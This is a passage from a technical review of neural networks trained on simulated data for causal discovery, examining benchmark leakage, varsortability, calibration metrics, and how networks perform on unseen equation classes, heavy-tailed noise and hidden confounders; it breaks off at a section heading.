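Even after a mechanism class is removed from the simulator, the network may still train on similar mechanisms. For example, simulators often build nonlinear equations from small neural networks with random weights, which can approximate almost any smooth curve. Arrow's simulator does this with up to 64 hidden units. Holding out splines to test Arrow therefore excludes one way of generating curves but leaves many of the curves themselves in the training prior.

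Linear equations can leak in the same way. The function tanh(0.1x), a typical building block of such networks, differs from the line 0.1x by only 1.3% at x = 2. If x is standardized, most of its values lie between -2 and 2, so a supposedly nonlinear world with small weights is practically linear over most of its data.

One way to check for this kind of leak is to train a classifier to distinguish datasets of the withheld class from those of the retained classes. If it does no better than chance, the retained classes probably already produce such data. If the retained causal models that produce this data have the same graph or effect as the withheld ones, the network has in effect trained on the withheld class, and its test score will be too high. If the graph or effect differs, as when a direct effect imitates a hidden confounder, nothing has leaked. The test is then valid, and we should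 expect the network to make confident errors.

Shared code can also inflate test scores when the training and test generators call the same functions for drawing graphs and coefficients. Montagna and colleagues, for instance, draw linear coefficients with absolute values between 0.5 and 3, leaving out smaller ones because they make a real effect hard to detect. A network trained on such data can learn that weak effects don't occur, and it will score better for this on a test that reuses the code. Writing the test generator independently would remove this advantage.

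A class withheld from one version of a model may be in another version's training data. Lorch and colleagues withheld Cauchy and Laplace noise from training in their published experiments, but according to Deng and colleagues, the released version of AVICI that they tested was trained on both. Repeating the original noise test on that version therefore doesn't test a withheld class.

### Variance as a giveaway

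The best-documented artifact of simulated data concerns variance. Take A → B with

B = wA + N

where N is independent noise. The variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of N. Unless w is small, B varies more than A. Further down the graph the variances keep accumulating, so sorting the variables by variance gives something close to the causal order.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, named this property varsortability and defined it as

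v = (directed paths that end at a variable with higher variance than the one they start from) / (all directed paths)

with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means that variance alone reveals the causal order. In linear simulations with commonly used settings v averaged above 0.94, and in common nonlinear ones above 0.71. Reisach and colleagues then built a deliberately simple baseline, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched the leading optimization-based algorithms of the time. When they standardized the data, those algorithms no longer recovered the true graph.

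This help is generally not available in real data, because variance depends on the units of measurement. Recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its variance by a million.

Variance can indicate causal order in many mechanism classes, so a network trained only on linear data could learn to sort variables by variance and also get the arrows right on nonlinear data. It would then appear to have generalized to an unseen class of equation. Running the sorting baseline on the withheld datasets is an easy check, since a high score means that the causal order can be recovered from variance alone.

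Standardizing the finished dataset removes the differences in variance, but Reisach and colleagues show that a pattern in the covariances can remain. Suppose a chain starts with a variable of variance 1, and each later variable is the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The correlation between the k-th variable and the next is √(k/(k+1)), or 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87 for the first three pairs. Standardization doesn't change correlations, so a network can still infer which end of the chain comes first from the weaker correlations there.

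Thompson and colleagues avoid this by standardizing each simulated variable before it influences any others. Every link in the chain above would then have a correlation of 0.71. Montagna and colleagues standardize only the finished data, which is enough to remove these cues in their case because they use two variables, whose single correlation is the same in both directions.

### CausalArena and the overlap between training and testing

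CausalArena is meant to address overlap between test worlds and training data across a whole field of models. Li and colleagues compared 18 methods on 1,200 SCMs: 1,000 are synthetic, 100 describe operational processes such as how households respond to wildfire smoke, and 100 are built around scientific formulas such as the correction of air pressure to sea level. Half of each family is public. Li and colleagues reserve the other half for a leaderboard and plan to release it in stages, because any public test world may end up in a later model's training data.

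The reserve protects against a model that has trained on the exact test worlds. It offers less protection against a model that has trained on similar ones, because the reserved synthetic worlds come from the same generator as the public ones, and the paper describes the generator's sampling rules in detail. Li and colleagues say that disclosure and new versions make overlap between training and test data easier to discuss but don't remove it permanently.

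The main measure of accuracy is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted arrows that exist) and recall (the share of existing arrows that the method predicts). The table gives the average F1 on purely observational data for some of the methods. GIES is a conventional algorithm that searches over graphs, and the control regresses the variables on one another in a random order.

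| Method | Synthetic | Operational | Formula-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| CauScale | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| AVICI | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

CauScale scores well above AVICI on synthetic worlds but well below it on formula-based ones, where CauScale barely beats the control. FoundCause leads on all three families, but its score falls to 0.21 on 13 real datasets with published graphs, where CDFM leads with 0.39. The published graphs may contain errors, so the real-data ranking is less certain than the others.

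Li and colleagues also looked for overlap directly. For each of the seven pretrained networks, they went through papers and code to list which graph families, equation families, noise families and distributions of the starting variables its training had covered. Average coverage ranged from 13% for CauScale and SEA to 49% for FoundCause. They then measured each network's lead over the average of four conventional graph-search algorithms,

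R = (F1 of the network − average F1 of the four) / average F1 of the four

once on the covered categories and once on the others. Subtracting the average F1 of the conventional algorithms in this way allows for some categories being harder for everyone. Of the 28 comparisons (seven networks, four kinds of category), 20 showed a smaller lead on uncovered categories, but the differences were mostly small. AVICI had the largest average drop, of 6 percentage points. TabCausal lost 4 points and FoundCause about none, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

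This is only weak reassurance about withheld classes. Nobody retrained a network with a class removed, so the covered and uncovered categories differ in other ways too. More importantly, each synthetic world mixes several kinds of equation, from two to four kinds with 10 variables and up to ten kinds with 100. Li and colleagues score an equation family by the F1 of every world that contains it, which also counts the arrows that use other equations. A world in which one variable in ten has an unfamiliar equation therefore counts in full as an uncovered case. That would shrink any measured drop in F1, and a proper held-out test could find a much larger one.

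CausalArena also leaves hidden confounders for a later version and scores only predicted graphs, so it can't show whether any network was suitably uncertain.

### Scores for graphs

The standard score for a predicted graph is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of changes that would turn it into the true graph:

SHD = arrows to add + arrows to delete + arrows to reverse

With two variables and one arrow, the SHD is 0 for the right direction and 1 for the wrong one, so guessing the direction at random averages 0.5. For larger graphs, Thompson and colleagues divide the SHD by the number of true arrows, so a method that predicts no arrows scores 1. On data simulated from a 44-variable network called MAGIC-NIAB, Arrow had the best score of six methods, 0.98, which is only slightly better than predicting no arrows.

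Researchers compute SHD and F1 on a definite graph, which they usually get by keeping the arrows with a probability above 0.5, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. Lorch and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which uses the probabilities only to rank the arrows. Squaring every probability would leave this area unchanged, so it can't detect overconfidence either.

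The log score does use the size of the probabilities. For M test datasets with true graphs G₁ to G_M it is

log score = (1/M) Σ log q(Gₘ | Dₘ)

where q is the network's output. It is the training objective of the first section with the sign reversed, applied to test data. Higher is better, and on average a network does best by reporting its honest probabilities. For effects, the density that the network assigns to the true effect takes the place of q. For networks that give a probability r to each arrow separately, one can add up log r for the arrows that exist and log(1 − r) for those that don't. Thompson and colleagues prove that the best possible value of this sum comes from the correct posterior probability of each arrow. It says nothing about whether the network knows which arrows go together.

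Entropy measures how spread out the output is, whatever the truth:

H = −Σ q(G | D) log q(G | D)

The sum runs over all graphs. H is 0 for complete certainty and log 2, or 0.69, for an even split between two graphs. H also depends on the output format. On the unidentifiable two-variable problem, AVICI outputs separate probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.42, which give an entropy of 1.37. This is about the same as for an even split between four graphs, although only two are possible. A comparison model with the same format has the same defect, so the difference in entropy between the two networks is easier to interpret than either value.

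Calibration of edge probabilities asks whether arrows with a stated probability of 70% exist 70% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), sort all N possible arrows into bins by their stated probability, then take

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of arrows in bin b, f_b is the share of them that exist, and p_b is their average stated probability. Lorch and colleagues found values between 0.011 and 0.024 for AVICI on graphs of 30 variables, with changed graphs, parameters and noise. That was better than any of the other methods they tried.

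The ECE can be low despite serious errors in sparse graphs. Thirty variables have 870 possible arrows, most of them absent and easy to rule out. Suppose a network assigns 95% probability to 20 arrows that don't exist and is perfectly calibrated on the other 850. Its ECE is (20/870) × 0.95, or 0.022. AVICI's calibration plots stay close to the ideal line at all probability levels, so it didn't make this kind of error, but a held-out test should report the calibration of high-probability arrows separately.

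### Scores for effects

For an effect network, the formula for coverage over M test datasets is

coverage = (1/M) × (number of datasets with lower limit ≤ true effect ≤ upper limit)

The relative width sets the network's intervals against those of the comparison model:

relative width = average width without the class / average width with the class

The two measures are needed together. In the hidden-confounder example of the previous section, the interval was 0.10 wide without the class and 1.96 wide with it (for a bias with standard deviation 0.5). The relative width is 0.05, a clear collapse. In the curve example, the widths were 0.48 and 0.38, a relative width of about 1.3. The network without the class has the wider interval and would pass on width alone, yet it misses the true value by a long way.

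Causal studies report coverage much less often than accuracy, although Robertson and colleagues did measure it for Do-PFN.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

When the data can't settle an arrow's direction, a network that gives 99% probability to a random direction makes as many errors as one that gives 50% to each, but the two networks get different results on the other scores.

| Score | 99% on a random direction | 50% on each direction |
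|---|---|---|
| Average SHD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average log score | −2.31 | −0.69 |
| Entropy | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 0.49 | 0 |

Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish collapse from widening, but recent work mostly reports accuracy. *DAG-FM* scores its unseen classes by precision, F1, normalized SHD and how well the network orders the variables. Thompson and colleagues use normalized SHD, F1 and a ranking score.

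The 50:50 output is inappropriate if the comparison model gets the direction right 98% of the time, because the data did contain the answer.

### Calibration on the training prior

Developers often check a network with simulation-based calibration. They draw a parameter from the prior, simulate a dataset from it, run the network on that dataset, and record where the true parameter falls in the network's posterior. Over many repetitions, the true parameter should fall below the posterior's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its median 50% of the time, and likewise for other percentiles.

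A network can pass this check and still be useless on a withheld class. If class k makes up a share π_k of the simulated worlds and the network's coverage on it is C_k, the check measures only

average coverage = Σ π_k C_k

For a withheld class π_k is zero, so C_k could be anything between 0 and 100% without changing the result.

The average can also mislead about classes that were in training. If a network has 100% coverage on 95% of the worlds and 0% on the remaining 5%, its average coverage is 95%. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, describe the same problem for regions of parameter space, where biases in opposite directions can cancel. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* gives a more extreme example, in which a network that returns the prior whatever the data passes perfectly.

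Säilynoja and colleagues propose a version that focuses on the observed dataset. It draws parameters from the posterior given that dataset, simulates new data from them, and checks whether inference from the observed and simulated data together is calibrated. This finds faults that would be harder to detect when averaging over the whole prior. But the simulated data still come from the assumed model, so the check cannot detect a mechanism that the model lacks.

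*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for each parameter value. So even if the comparison model gives the exact posterior under the broader prior, its 95% intervals may contain the truth less than 95% of the time on the withheld class alone. In the previous section's example, a 10% prior probability of confounding was too low for the interval to reach the truth. The result can therefore depend on what share of the comparison model's training worlds comes from the withheld class, so a test should report that share and preferably try several values.

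### Varying the sample size

Coverage at one sample size can make a collapsing network look nearly fine. Suppose a network returns a normal 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of its estimate, and the missing class biases the estimate by b standard errors. The coverage is then

Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For b = 1 this is Φ(0.96) − Φ(−2.96), or about 83%. For b = 2 it is about 48%, and for b = 4 about 2%.

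The bias from a missing mechanism typically settles at a fixed value. Quadrupling the data halves the standard error and therefore doubles b. If b is 1 at 1,000 observations, coverage changes as follows.

| Observations | Bias in standard errors | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 83% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 48% |
| 16,000 | 4 | 2% |

At 250 observations per dataset, the network's intervals have 92% coverage, so it seems almost perfectly calibrated. With 100 test datasets, the sampling error of the measured coverage is about 2 percentage points, so the test could easily miss the shortfall. With 1,500 test datasets, the error is about 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect the shortfall, but 92% would still look like a minor fault. The interval is narrowing around the wrong value, and this becomes clear only with more observations per dataset.

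A held-out test should therefore repeat steps 5 and 6 at several sample sizes, each a few times larger than the last. If uncertainty collapses, coverage falls as in the table. If the data can't determine an effect and uncertainty widens as it should, the interval width levels off near the comparison model's and coverage holds. For graphs, entropy falling towards zero while the SHD stays high indicates collapse.

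The sample sizes must stay within the range the network trained on, or the sweep breaks the rule in step 4. Li and colleagues varied the number of observations from 100 to 10,000 on 100 synthetic worlds with 30 variables. FoundCause improved from an F1 of 0.43 to 0.66. Arrow and CauScale peaked at around 1,000 to 2,000 observations and then got worse, Arrow from 0.36 to 0.33 and CauScale from 0.41 to 0.35. Arrow had never trained on more than 2,000 observations, and CauScale's synthetic training used exactly 1,000, so the unfamiliar dataset size may well explain the decline. An unfamiliar size doesn't always cause a decline, since AVICI trained on 200 observations and kept improving well beyond that. Running the comparison model through the same sweep helps to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the missing mechanism class. If the comparison model also gets worse at 10,000 observations,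 the missing class can't be the whole explanation.

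## What happens when the equations or the noise are of an unseen kind?

Accuracy usually falls, and the size of the drop seems to depend mainly on how much the new equations or noise differ from the training prior. In the simplest setting, with two variables and a whole class of equations missing from training, networks did no better than guessing. Networks in other studies lost much less accuracy, but most of them faced milder changes. Of the five studies that supply most of the evidence, only one checked whether the networks' probabilities were still reliable.

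### Two variables and a missing class of equation

Montagna and colleagues trained the graph network CSIvA to tell which of two variables causes the other. They trained each copy of the network on 15,000 datasets of 1,500 observations, all generated by one class of equation: linear, nonlinear with additive noise, or post-nonlinear. The nonlinear functions were small neural networks with random weights, and the post-nonlinear equations cubed the sum of the function's output and the noise.

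The noise had a randomly generated shape, made by passing Gaussian draws through another small network. As in their Gumbel experiment, they averaged the error rates of three trained copies for each condition.

Most networks made almost no errors on the class they were trained on, but their error rate on the other classes was close to 0.5, the rate expected from guessing. The same happened when the curves came from a Gaussian process, another common way of generating random smooth functions.

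A likely reason is that the evidence for causal direction differs between mechanism classes. A network trained on linear data can succeed by fitting a straight line in each direction and choosing the one whose residual is independent of the presumed cause. On curved data, the residual depends on the presumed cause in both directions, and the direction with the weaker dependence may be the wrong one.

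Montagna and colleagues tested unseen noise by keeping the class of equation fixed and replacing the randomly shaped noise with standard distributions such as the uniform, exponential and Gumbel. Some of these changes did little harm and others did a lot, with no clear pattern.

Montagna and colleagues then trained CSIvA on mixtures of equation classes, still with 15,000 datasets in total. Three networks each trained on a different pair of classes, and a fourth trained on all three. The error fell from about 0.5 to about 0.2 on linear and nonlinear test data, and was lower still on post-nonlinear data. Most of this improvement comes from adding the missing class to the training data, since three of the four mixtures include any given test class. Only the one mixture that leaves it out, such as the nonlinear and post-nonlinear mixture tested on linear data, shows whether a broader prior helps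 with a class that is still absent. They report that training on mixtures always beat training on a single class, so breadth may have helped there too, but the figure of 0.2 describes the mixtures as a group.

The mixtures that include the test class can also serve as comparison models. When Montagna and colleagues used the full 15,000 datasets for each class, the mixed networks were about as accurate as networks trained on the test class alone. The data therefore contained the answer, and an ideal posterior would have been narrow and correct. The networks that did no better than guessing failed because their training had left out the test class.

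Mixing the noise distributions worked even better. A network trained on six of them had an error below 0.1 on nearly all six, and about 0.2 on the randomly shaped noise when the equations were linear or nonlinear. But all six were in its training data. As Montagna and colleagues point out, one can list the main classes of equation, but there are endless possible noise distributions, so some will always be missing from the training data.

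These experiments cover one architecture and count only errors, so they do not show how confident the networks' predictions were. This matters because networks with the same error rate can differ in confidence. In another experiment, CSIvA was trained on linear Gaussian data, where the causal direction is not identifiable, and tested on classes where it is. The error was again about 0.5. The network had learned to split its probability evenly between the two directions, and it presumably kept doing so on the test classes. The networks trained on identifiable classes had learned to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If they kept doing so on an unseen class, which seems likely, about half of their near-certain predictions were wrong.

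The restriction to two variables also makes the test unusually hard, because all the information about direction must come from the shape of the equation and the noise. In larger graphs, independence between variables can also reveal direction. Suppose X and Y both cause Z and are otherwise unrelated. Then X and Y are independent, but each is correlated with Z. If there are no hidden confounders, an arrow from Z to either of them would ordinarily make X and Y correlated too. This reasoning works for almost any equations, so in principle a network could use it on a class it had never trained on.

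### Ten variables

Deng and colleagues tested larger graphs, with ten variables. The equations were linear, random Fourier features (sums of random waves, which give smooth curves) or Chebyshev polynomials. They trained AVICI on 2,000 datasets of 200 observations that differed from the test data in one respect: the family of graphs, the noise or the equations. For example, a network might train on polynomials and then be tested on Fourier curves with the same noise and family of graphs. All three changes lowered accuracy, and new equations lowered it most.

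They repeated the experiment with a second network, SiCL, and scored it on whether it found the links between variables, ignoring direction. The score is the AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen true link gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. The table averages their results over six kinds of test data.

| Training data, compared with test data | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest |
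|---|---|---|
| Same in every respect | 93.0 | 81.4 to 100 |
| Different graph family | 79.6 | 65.8 to 94.0 |
| Different noise | 79.8 | 60.0 to 91.7 |
| Different equations | 67.7 | 58.4 to 83.8 |
| Familiar parts in new combinations | 77.5 | 64.4 to 91.2 |

Of the three single changes, new equations did the most harm in four of the six cases. SiCL's score ignores direction, so a worse score means the network had trouble even telling which variables were linked. A general test for dependence does not require knowing the equations, but the network probably could not learn one from 2,000 small datasets.

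For the last row, the training data contained every type of equation, graph and noise, but not in the combinations used for testing. Deng and colleagues conclude that the networks memorize whole configurations and don't learn the parts separately. That may be so, but two features of the design would lower the scores anyway. First, each training combination supplied only about 330 datasets, against 2,000 for the network trained on the test combination. Second, the only linear worlds in the mixture had Gaussian noise, which generally leaves directions undetermined, so AVICI could not learn that the noise in a linear world can reveal the direction, as it does in the linear test data.

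Their most striking comparison uses the released version of AVICI, which was trained on a much wider range of simulated data. It scored 97.8 on synthetic data like its training data, but only 62.3 on the Sachs dataset, a standard benchmark with 853 measurements of 11 proteins and a graph based on biological knowledge. The table also gives its scores on two less familiar kinds of synthetic data, and the scores of NoGAM and SCORE, two conventional methods with no training phase.

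| Method | Fourier curves, Gaussian noise | Polynomials, Gaussian noise | Linear, uniform noise | Sachs proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVICI (released) | 97.8 | 81.7 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| NoGAM | 87.6 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 64.9 |
| SCORE | 86.9 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 64.9 |

All the conventional methods that Deng and colleagues tried on the protein data scored between 61.8 and 67.1, so AVICI's 62.3 is typical. Real data may contain hidden confounders, feedback and measurement error, and the published graph may have mistakes. The drop from 97.8 to 62.3 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of unseen equations.

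The synthetic columns are more informative. AVICI scored 16 points lower on polynomials than on Fourier curves, but NoGAM and SCORE also scored 15 and 18 points lower. The polynomial data seem to be harder for all three methods, and there is little sign that AVICI lost more because it wasn't trained on them. AVICI wasn't trained on uniform noise either, and there its score fell by 22 points while the other two fell by 8 and 5. This comparison is rough, because all three methods' scores varied a lot between the uniform-noise datasets, but it suggests that unseen noise can hurt a broadly trained network more than an unseen kind of curve.

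### The more favourable results

Lorch and colleagues describe AVICI as highly robust to changes in the data. Their hardest benchmark combined new graph families, coefficients from unseen ranges, and Laplace and Cauchy noise in place of Gaussian. With 30 variables and 1,000 observations, AVICI had an F1 score of 0.67 when the equations were linear and 0.62 when they were nonlinear. The best of five conventional methods scored 0.55 and 0.48.

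AVICI thus stayed ahead of the other methods but lost some accuracy. The loss was small on linear systems. On nonlinear systems, in a version of the test that also included interventions, its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.97 on familiar data to 0.65 on the new data.

Mahajan, Gladrow and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations*, studied a different task, in which a network called Cond-FiP estimates the equations from a dataset and its causal graph. They trained it on about four million simulated worlds, then tested it on worlds increasingly far from the training prior. Shifts in the equations did little harm, but shifts in the noise did more, and the error grew with the size of the noise shift.

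This is the reverse of what Deng and colleagues found, but the two experiments have little in common. Cond-FiP is given the causal arrows, so it can't make the mistake that ruined CSIvA's results. Its training and test data both come from linear equations and Fourier curves, so the shifts change the parameters but not the class of equation. Cond-FiP is also scored by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight and so tends to rise when the noise becomes more extreme. Even for noise, the results are mixed. In a separate test, Cond-FiP was trained only on Gaussian noise but did about as well on noise with several peaks as methods that Mahajan and colleagues fitted from scratch to each dataset.

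*DAG-FM* reports four tests outside its training prior: graphs made of tightly linked communities, unseen noise, unseen equations, and a mix of those equations with familiar ones. DAG-FM beat the rival amortized networks in all four. But this doesn't show how much accuracy it lost outside that prior, and two of the tests differ less from the prior than they appear to.

The unseen noise comes from the half-normal and Weibull distributions. The Weibull here has a shape parameter of 1, which makes it an exponential distribution, and exponential noise was in the training data. The half-normal is new, but its skewness is 1.0, the same as that of a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 4, and the training data included gamma noise with shape parameters from 0.5 to 5.

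The supposedly unseen equations, Y = h(f(X) + g(X)U), also occur in training. One family of training equations has the form f(X) + g(X)U, where the cause X affects the spread of the noise U. After generating each training dataset, the simulator distorts a quarter of the variables on average, using the same functions that serve as h in the test. Distorting a variable from this family produces the withheld form. The family supplies about a fifth of the training equations, so roughly one training equation in twenty has that form.

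### Why the studies disagree

| Network | Amount of training | New in the test | What the score measures | Result | Calibration measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIvA | 15,000 datasets | Class of equation | Direction, two variables | Close to guessing | No |
| SiCL | 2,000 datasets | Class of equation | Links, ten variables | AUROC from 93 to 68 | No |
| AVICI (original) | 300,000 steps | Graphs, parameters and noise | Arrows, 30 variables, nonlinear | Precision-recall area from 0.97 to 0.65 | Yes |
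| Cond-FiP | 4 million datasets | Parameters or noise, by degrees | Size of errors, graph given | Little loss for equations, more for noise | No |
| DAG-FM | 32 million datasets | Graphs, noise or equations, one at a time | Arrows and causal order | Ahead of rival networks | No |

The distance between the test equations and the training prior probably explains most of the disagreement. The two networks that did worst on unseen equations were the two tested on a class outside their training prior. Cond-FiP and the original AVICI were tested on new parameters within a familiar class, and DAG-FM was tested on equations that its simulator already produced in another way.

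The metric matters too. A wrong direction is a complete failure when there are only two variables, but a network given 30 variables can reverse some arrows and still score well on the rest. When the graph is given, root-mean-square error doesn't test direction at all.

More training also seems to help. When Lorch and colleagues trained AVICI for 300,000 steps instead of 100,000, the area under the precision-recall curve rose only from 0.955 to 0.972 on familiar data, but from 0.589 to 0.650 on shifted data. Doubling the layers from four to eight had a similar effect. Part of the drop in performance on shifted data was therefore amortization error, which better training can reduce. The effect of broader training is harder to assess, because adding more kinds of data-generating process to the prior also brings any given test case closer to it. To separate the effect of breadth from that of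 closeness, someone would have to train a network as broad as DAG-FM with one whole family of equations left out, such as the post-nonlinear one, and ensure that no other part of the prior could produce those equations.

Only Lorch and colleagues measured calibration. AVICI's low calibration error under these shifts is encouraging, but the class of equation was the same in training and testing. The change of noise may also have made good calibration easier in linear systems. Gaussian noise generally leaves the direction of some arrows undetermined in these systems, so a network trained on it learns to give many arrows middling probabilities. Laplace or Cauchy noise adds information about direction, so the most likely mistake is underconfidence. Overconfidence would be more likely in the opposite case, where the training data determine the direction but the test data do not.

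The accuracy and ranking scores in the other studies can't fill this gap.

### Certainty about the mechanism family

*DAG-FM* proves that, given unlimited data, the posterior becomes certain of which family an equation belongs to. The proof looks at how the percentiles of the effect Y move as its cause X increases. Take a family in which X changes both the level and the spread of Y:

Y = g(X) + s(X)U

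If u is the 90th percentile of U, then the 90th percentile of Y at X = x is y = g(x) + s(x)u. Its slope in x is g′(x) + s′(x)u. Since u = (y − g(x))/s(x), we can write the slope in terms of x and y alone. The other families have simpler slopes.

| Family | Equation | Slope of the percentile through (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | wX + U | w |
| Nonlinear additive noise | g(X) + U | g′(x) |
| Variable spread | g(X) + s(X)U | g′(x) − g(x)s′(x)/s(x) + y·s′(x)/s(x) |
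| Post-nonlinear | h(g(X) + U) | g′(x) × h′(h⁻¹(y)) |

The first slope is constant, the second depends only on x, the third is a straight line in y, and the fourth is a function of x times a function of y. The slopes depend only on the distribution of the data, so with enough data one can tell which pattern holds. If every equation in the prior belongs to one of these families, the posterior probability of the right family goes to 1 as the data grow.

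A second theorem extends this certainty to the graph. It assumes that there are no hidden confounders, that every independence in the data reflects the graph's structure, and that some technical conditions hold. One of these allows only a finite number of post-nonlinear distortions h. *DAG-FM* justifies this condition on the grounds that a finite training run draws only finitely many. But the distortions have continuously varying parameters, so a new dataset will almost never contain one that was drawn in training. For post-nonlinear equations, the guarantee therefore strictly covers only the distortions drawn in training.

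In both theorems, the posterior becomes certain of one family because the data rule out the other three, which helps only if the true family is among the four.

An example shows how badly things can go when it isn't. Let X be standard normal and let it affect only the spread of Y:

Y = e^(X/2) × U

where U is also standard normal. Now take a prior that contains only the first two families, linear and nonlinear equations with additive noise, in either direction.

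In the true direction, the average of Y is 0 at every value of X, so the best additive-noise equation for Y is flat and treats the two variables as unrelated. In the wrong direction, an equation that predicts X from log|Y| explains about 17% of the variance of X, because values of Y far from zero, positive or negative, tend to occur when X is high. This improves the fit by about 0.09 per observation on the logarithmic scale of the earlier coin example. After 100 observations, the odds favor the wrong direction by about 10,000 to one, before a small penalty for estimating the curve. The posterior then puts almost all its probability on two false conclusions, that the noise is additive and that Y causes X.

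DAG-FM has some protection against this because its training prior includes a fifth family, in which Y can be almost any function of X and U. Many mechanisms outside the four families proven identifiable will be close to something in the fifth. But nobody has proved that the fifth family is identifiable, so the theorems don't cover the full prior.

The network routes each variable to one of six components, one of which is reserved for variables without causes and for cases that fit none of the families. But the training data can't include mechanism classes that are missing from the simulator, so the loss doesn't train the network to send unfamiliar mechanisms to that component.

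### Heavy tails

Heavy-tailed noise needs separate treatment because a network can find the right graph and still give a very poor estimate of the probability of an extreme event. Heavy tails can even make the graph easier to find. In Y = 0.8X + N, an extreme value of X makes Y extreme too, but an extreme value of N affects only Y. If every extreme X comes with an extreme Y, but not the reverse, X is probably the cause.

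The standard example is the Student-t distribution. With ν degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding a large value x falls roughly as 1/x^ν, far more slowly than for a Gaussian. The variance is finite only if ν is greater than 2. The Cauchy distribution is the case ν = 1, which has neither a finite variance nor a mean.

Standardization, the usual step of dividing each variable by its standard deviation, works poorly when the variance is infinite. Any finite dataset has a finite standard deviation, but for Cauchy data it does not converge as the sample grows. It is typically about 37 with 1,000 observations and 118 with 10,000, because a few enormous values dominate the sum of squares. Half of all Cauchy observations lie between −1 and 1, and standardization shrinks that range to about −0.03 to 0.03 in the smaller dataset and −0.01 to 0.01 in the larger one. The network then receives a tiny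 cluster and a few distant points, and any curve within the cluster is hard to detect.

Standardization also hides how extreme outliers are, because no value in a standardized dataset of n observations can exceed about √n (32 for 1,000 observations), whatever the original distribution. Dividing by the interquartile range instead would avoid both problems, since that range converges as the sample grows, even for Cauchy data.

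Published training priors vary in the noise tails they include. In *DAG-FM* too, the list of noise distributions understates what the network trained on. Cauchy noise looks like a withheld class because the listed Student-t noise, with 2.1 to 5 degrees of freedom, always has finite variance. But the simulator also raises some variables to powers of up to 2.5. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, raising the variable to the power 2.5 makes that chance fall as 1/x^1.2, and the variance becomes infinite.

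For someone interested in extreme events, the choice of noise class matters enormously. Compare a Gaussian with a Student-t distribution that has 3 degrees of freedom, both scaled to a variance of 1. A Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom normally has a variance of 3, so exceeding k standard deviations means exceeding k√3 on its usual scale. The chance of that has an exact formula:

P = [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)] / π

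For k = 6 this is (0.16515 − 0.16216)/π, or 0.00095. The table gives only the upper-tail probability for each threshold.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Gaussian | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,050 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 4,800 |

The two distributions give nearly the same chance of a value beyond 2 standard deviations, with the Gaussian's slightly higher. Beyond 6, the chances differ by a factor of almost a million. If a training prior contains only Gaussian noise, the exact posterior will put the chance of a value beyond 6 standard deviations at around one in a billion, even when the dataset contains a value that far out, because no other tail has any prior probability.

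A user who looks for such a value as a warning sign will often not find one. A dataset of 1,000 observations from this Student-t distribution has about a 61% chance of containing at least one value above 6 standard deviations. With 200 observations, the dataset size Deng and colleagues used for training, the chance is 17%.

Adding heavy-tailed noise to the prior solves only part of the problem, because a network's output format can also limit the tail. Suppose the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. To put the chance of exceeding 6 at about 1 in 1,000, it would have to report a standard deviation of 1.9 instead of 1. It would then put the chance of exceeding 2 at 15%, when the true figure is 2%. A mixture of several Gaussians could match both numbers, but beyond its widest component its tail would still fall off as fast as a Gaussian's. A histogram with a fixed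 top edge assigns no probability above that edge.

When testing Cond-FiP on real data, for example, Mahajan and colleagues generate new samples by estimating each variable's noise, fitting a Gaussian to it and drawing from that Gaussian. The Gaussian fit removes any heavy tail in the estimated noise, however well the network has learned the equations.

Even with a flexible output, training does little to correct errors in the tail of the predicted distribution. If the true chance of exceeding some threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the network predicts 1 in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0014. Predicting 60% for an event with an even chance raises it by 0.02, about 15 times as much. A network of limited size will therefore use most of its capacity to fit the middle of the distribution, unless the training objective gives extreme outcomes extra weight.

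None of the five studies scored estimates of the probability of an extreme outcome. Four scored graphs, and Cond-FiP scored typical errors and the overall match between two samples, and a few extreme points barely change those scores. The original AVICI results show that a graph network can perform reasonably well under Cauchy noise, but not how well an effect network would estimate the tail under an intervention. To test that, one could train an effect network on light-tailed noise, apply it to heavy-tailed data, and compare its predicted probability of exceeding a high threshold with the true probability.

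## What happens when hidden confounders were left out of training?

Leaving hidden confounders out of the training prior should make a network overconfident about effects, as the linear Gaussian example suggested. Experiments partly support this. A network trained on hidden confounders can learn to give suitably wide predictions when one is present, and a network trained without them gives intervals that are too narrow even when the data include every confounder. But none of the papers discussed here trains the same network both ways and compares the intervals.

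### A network trained with hidden confounders

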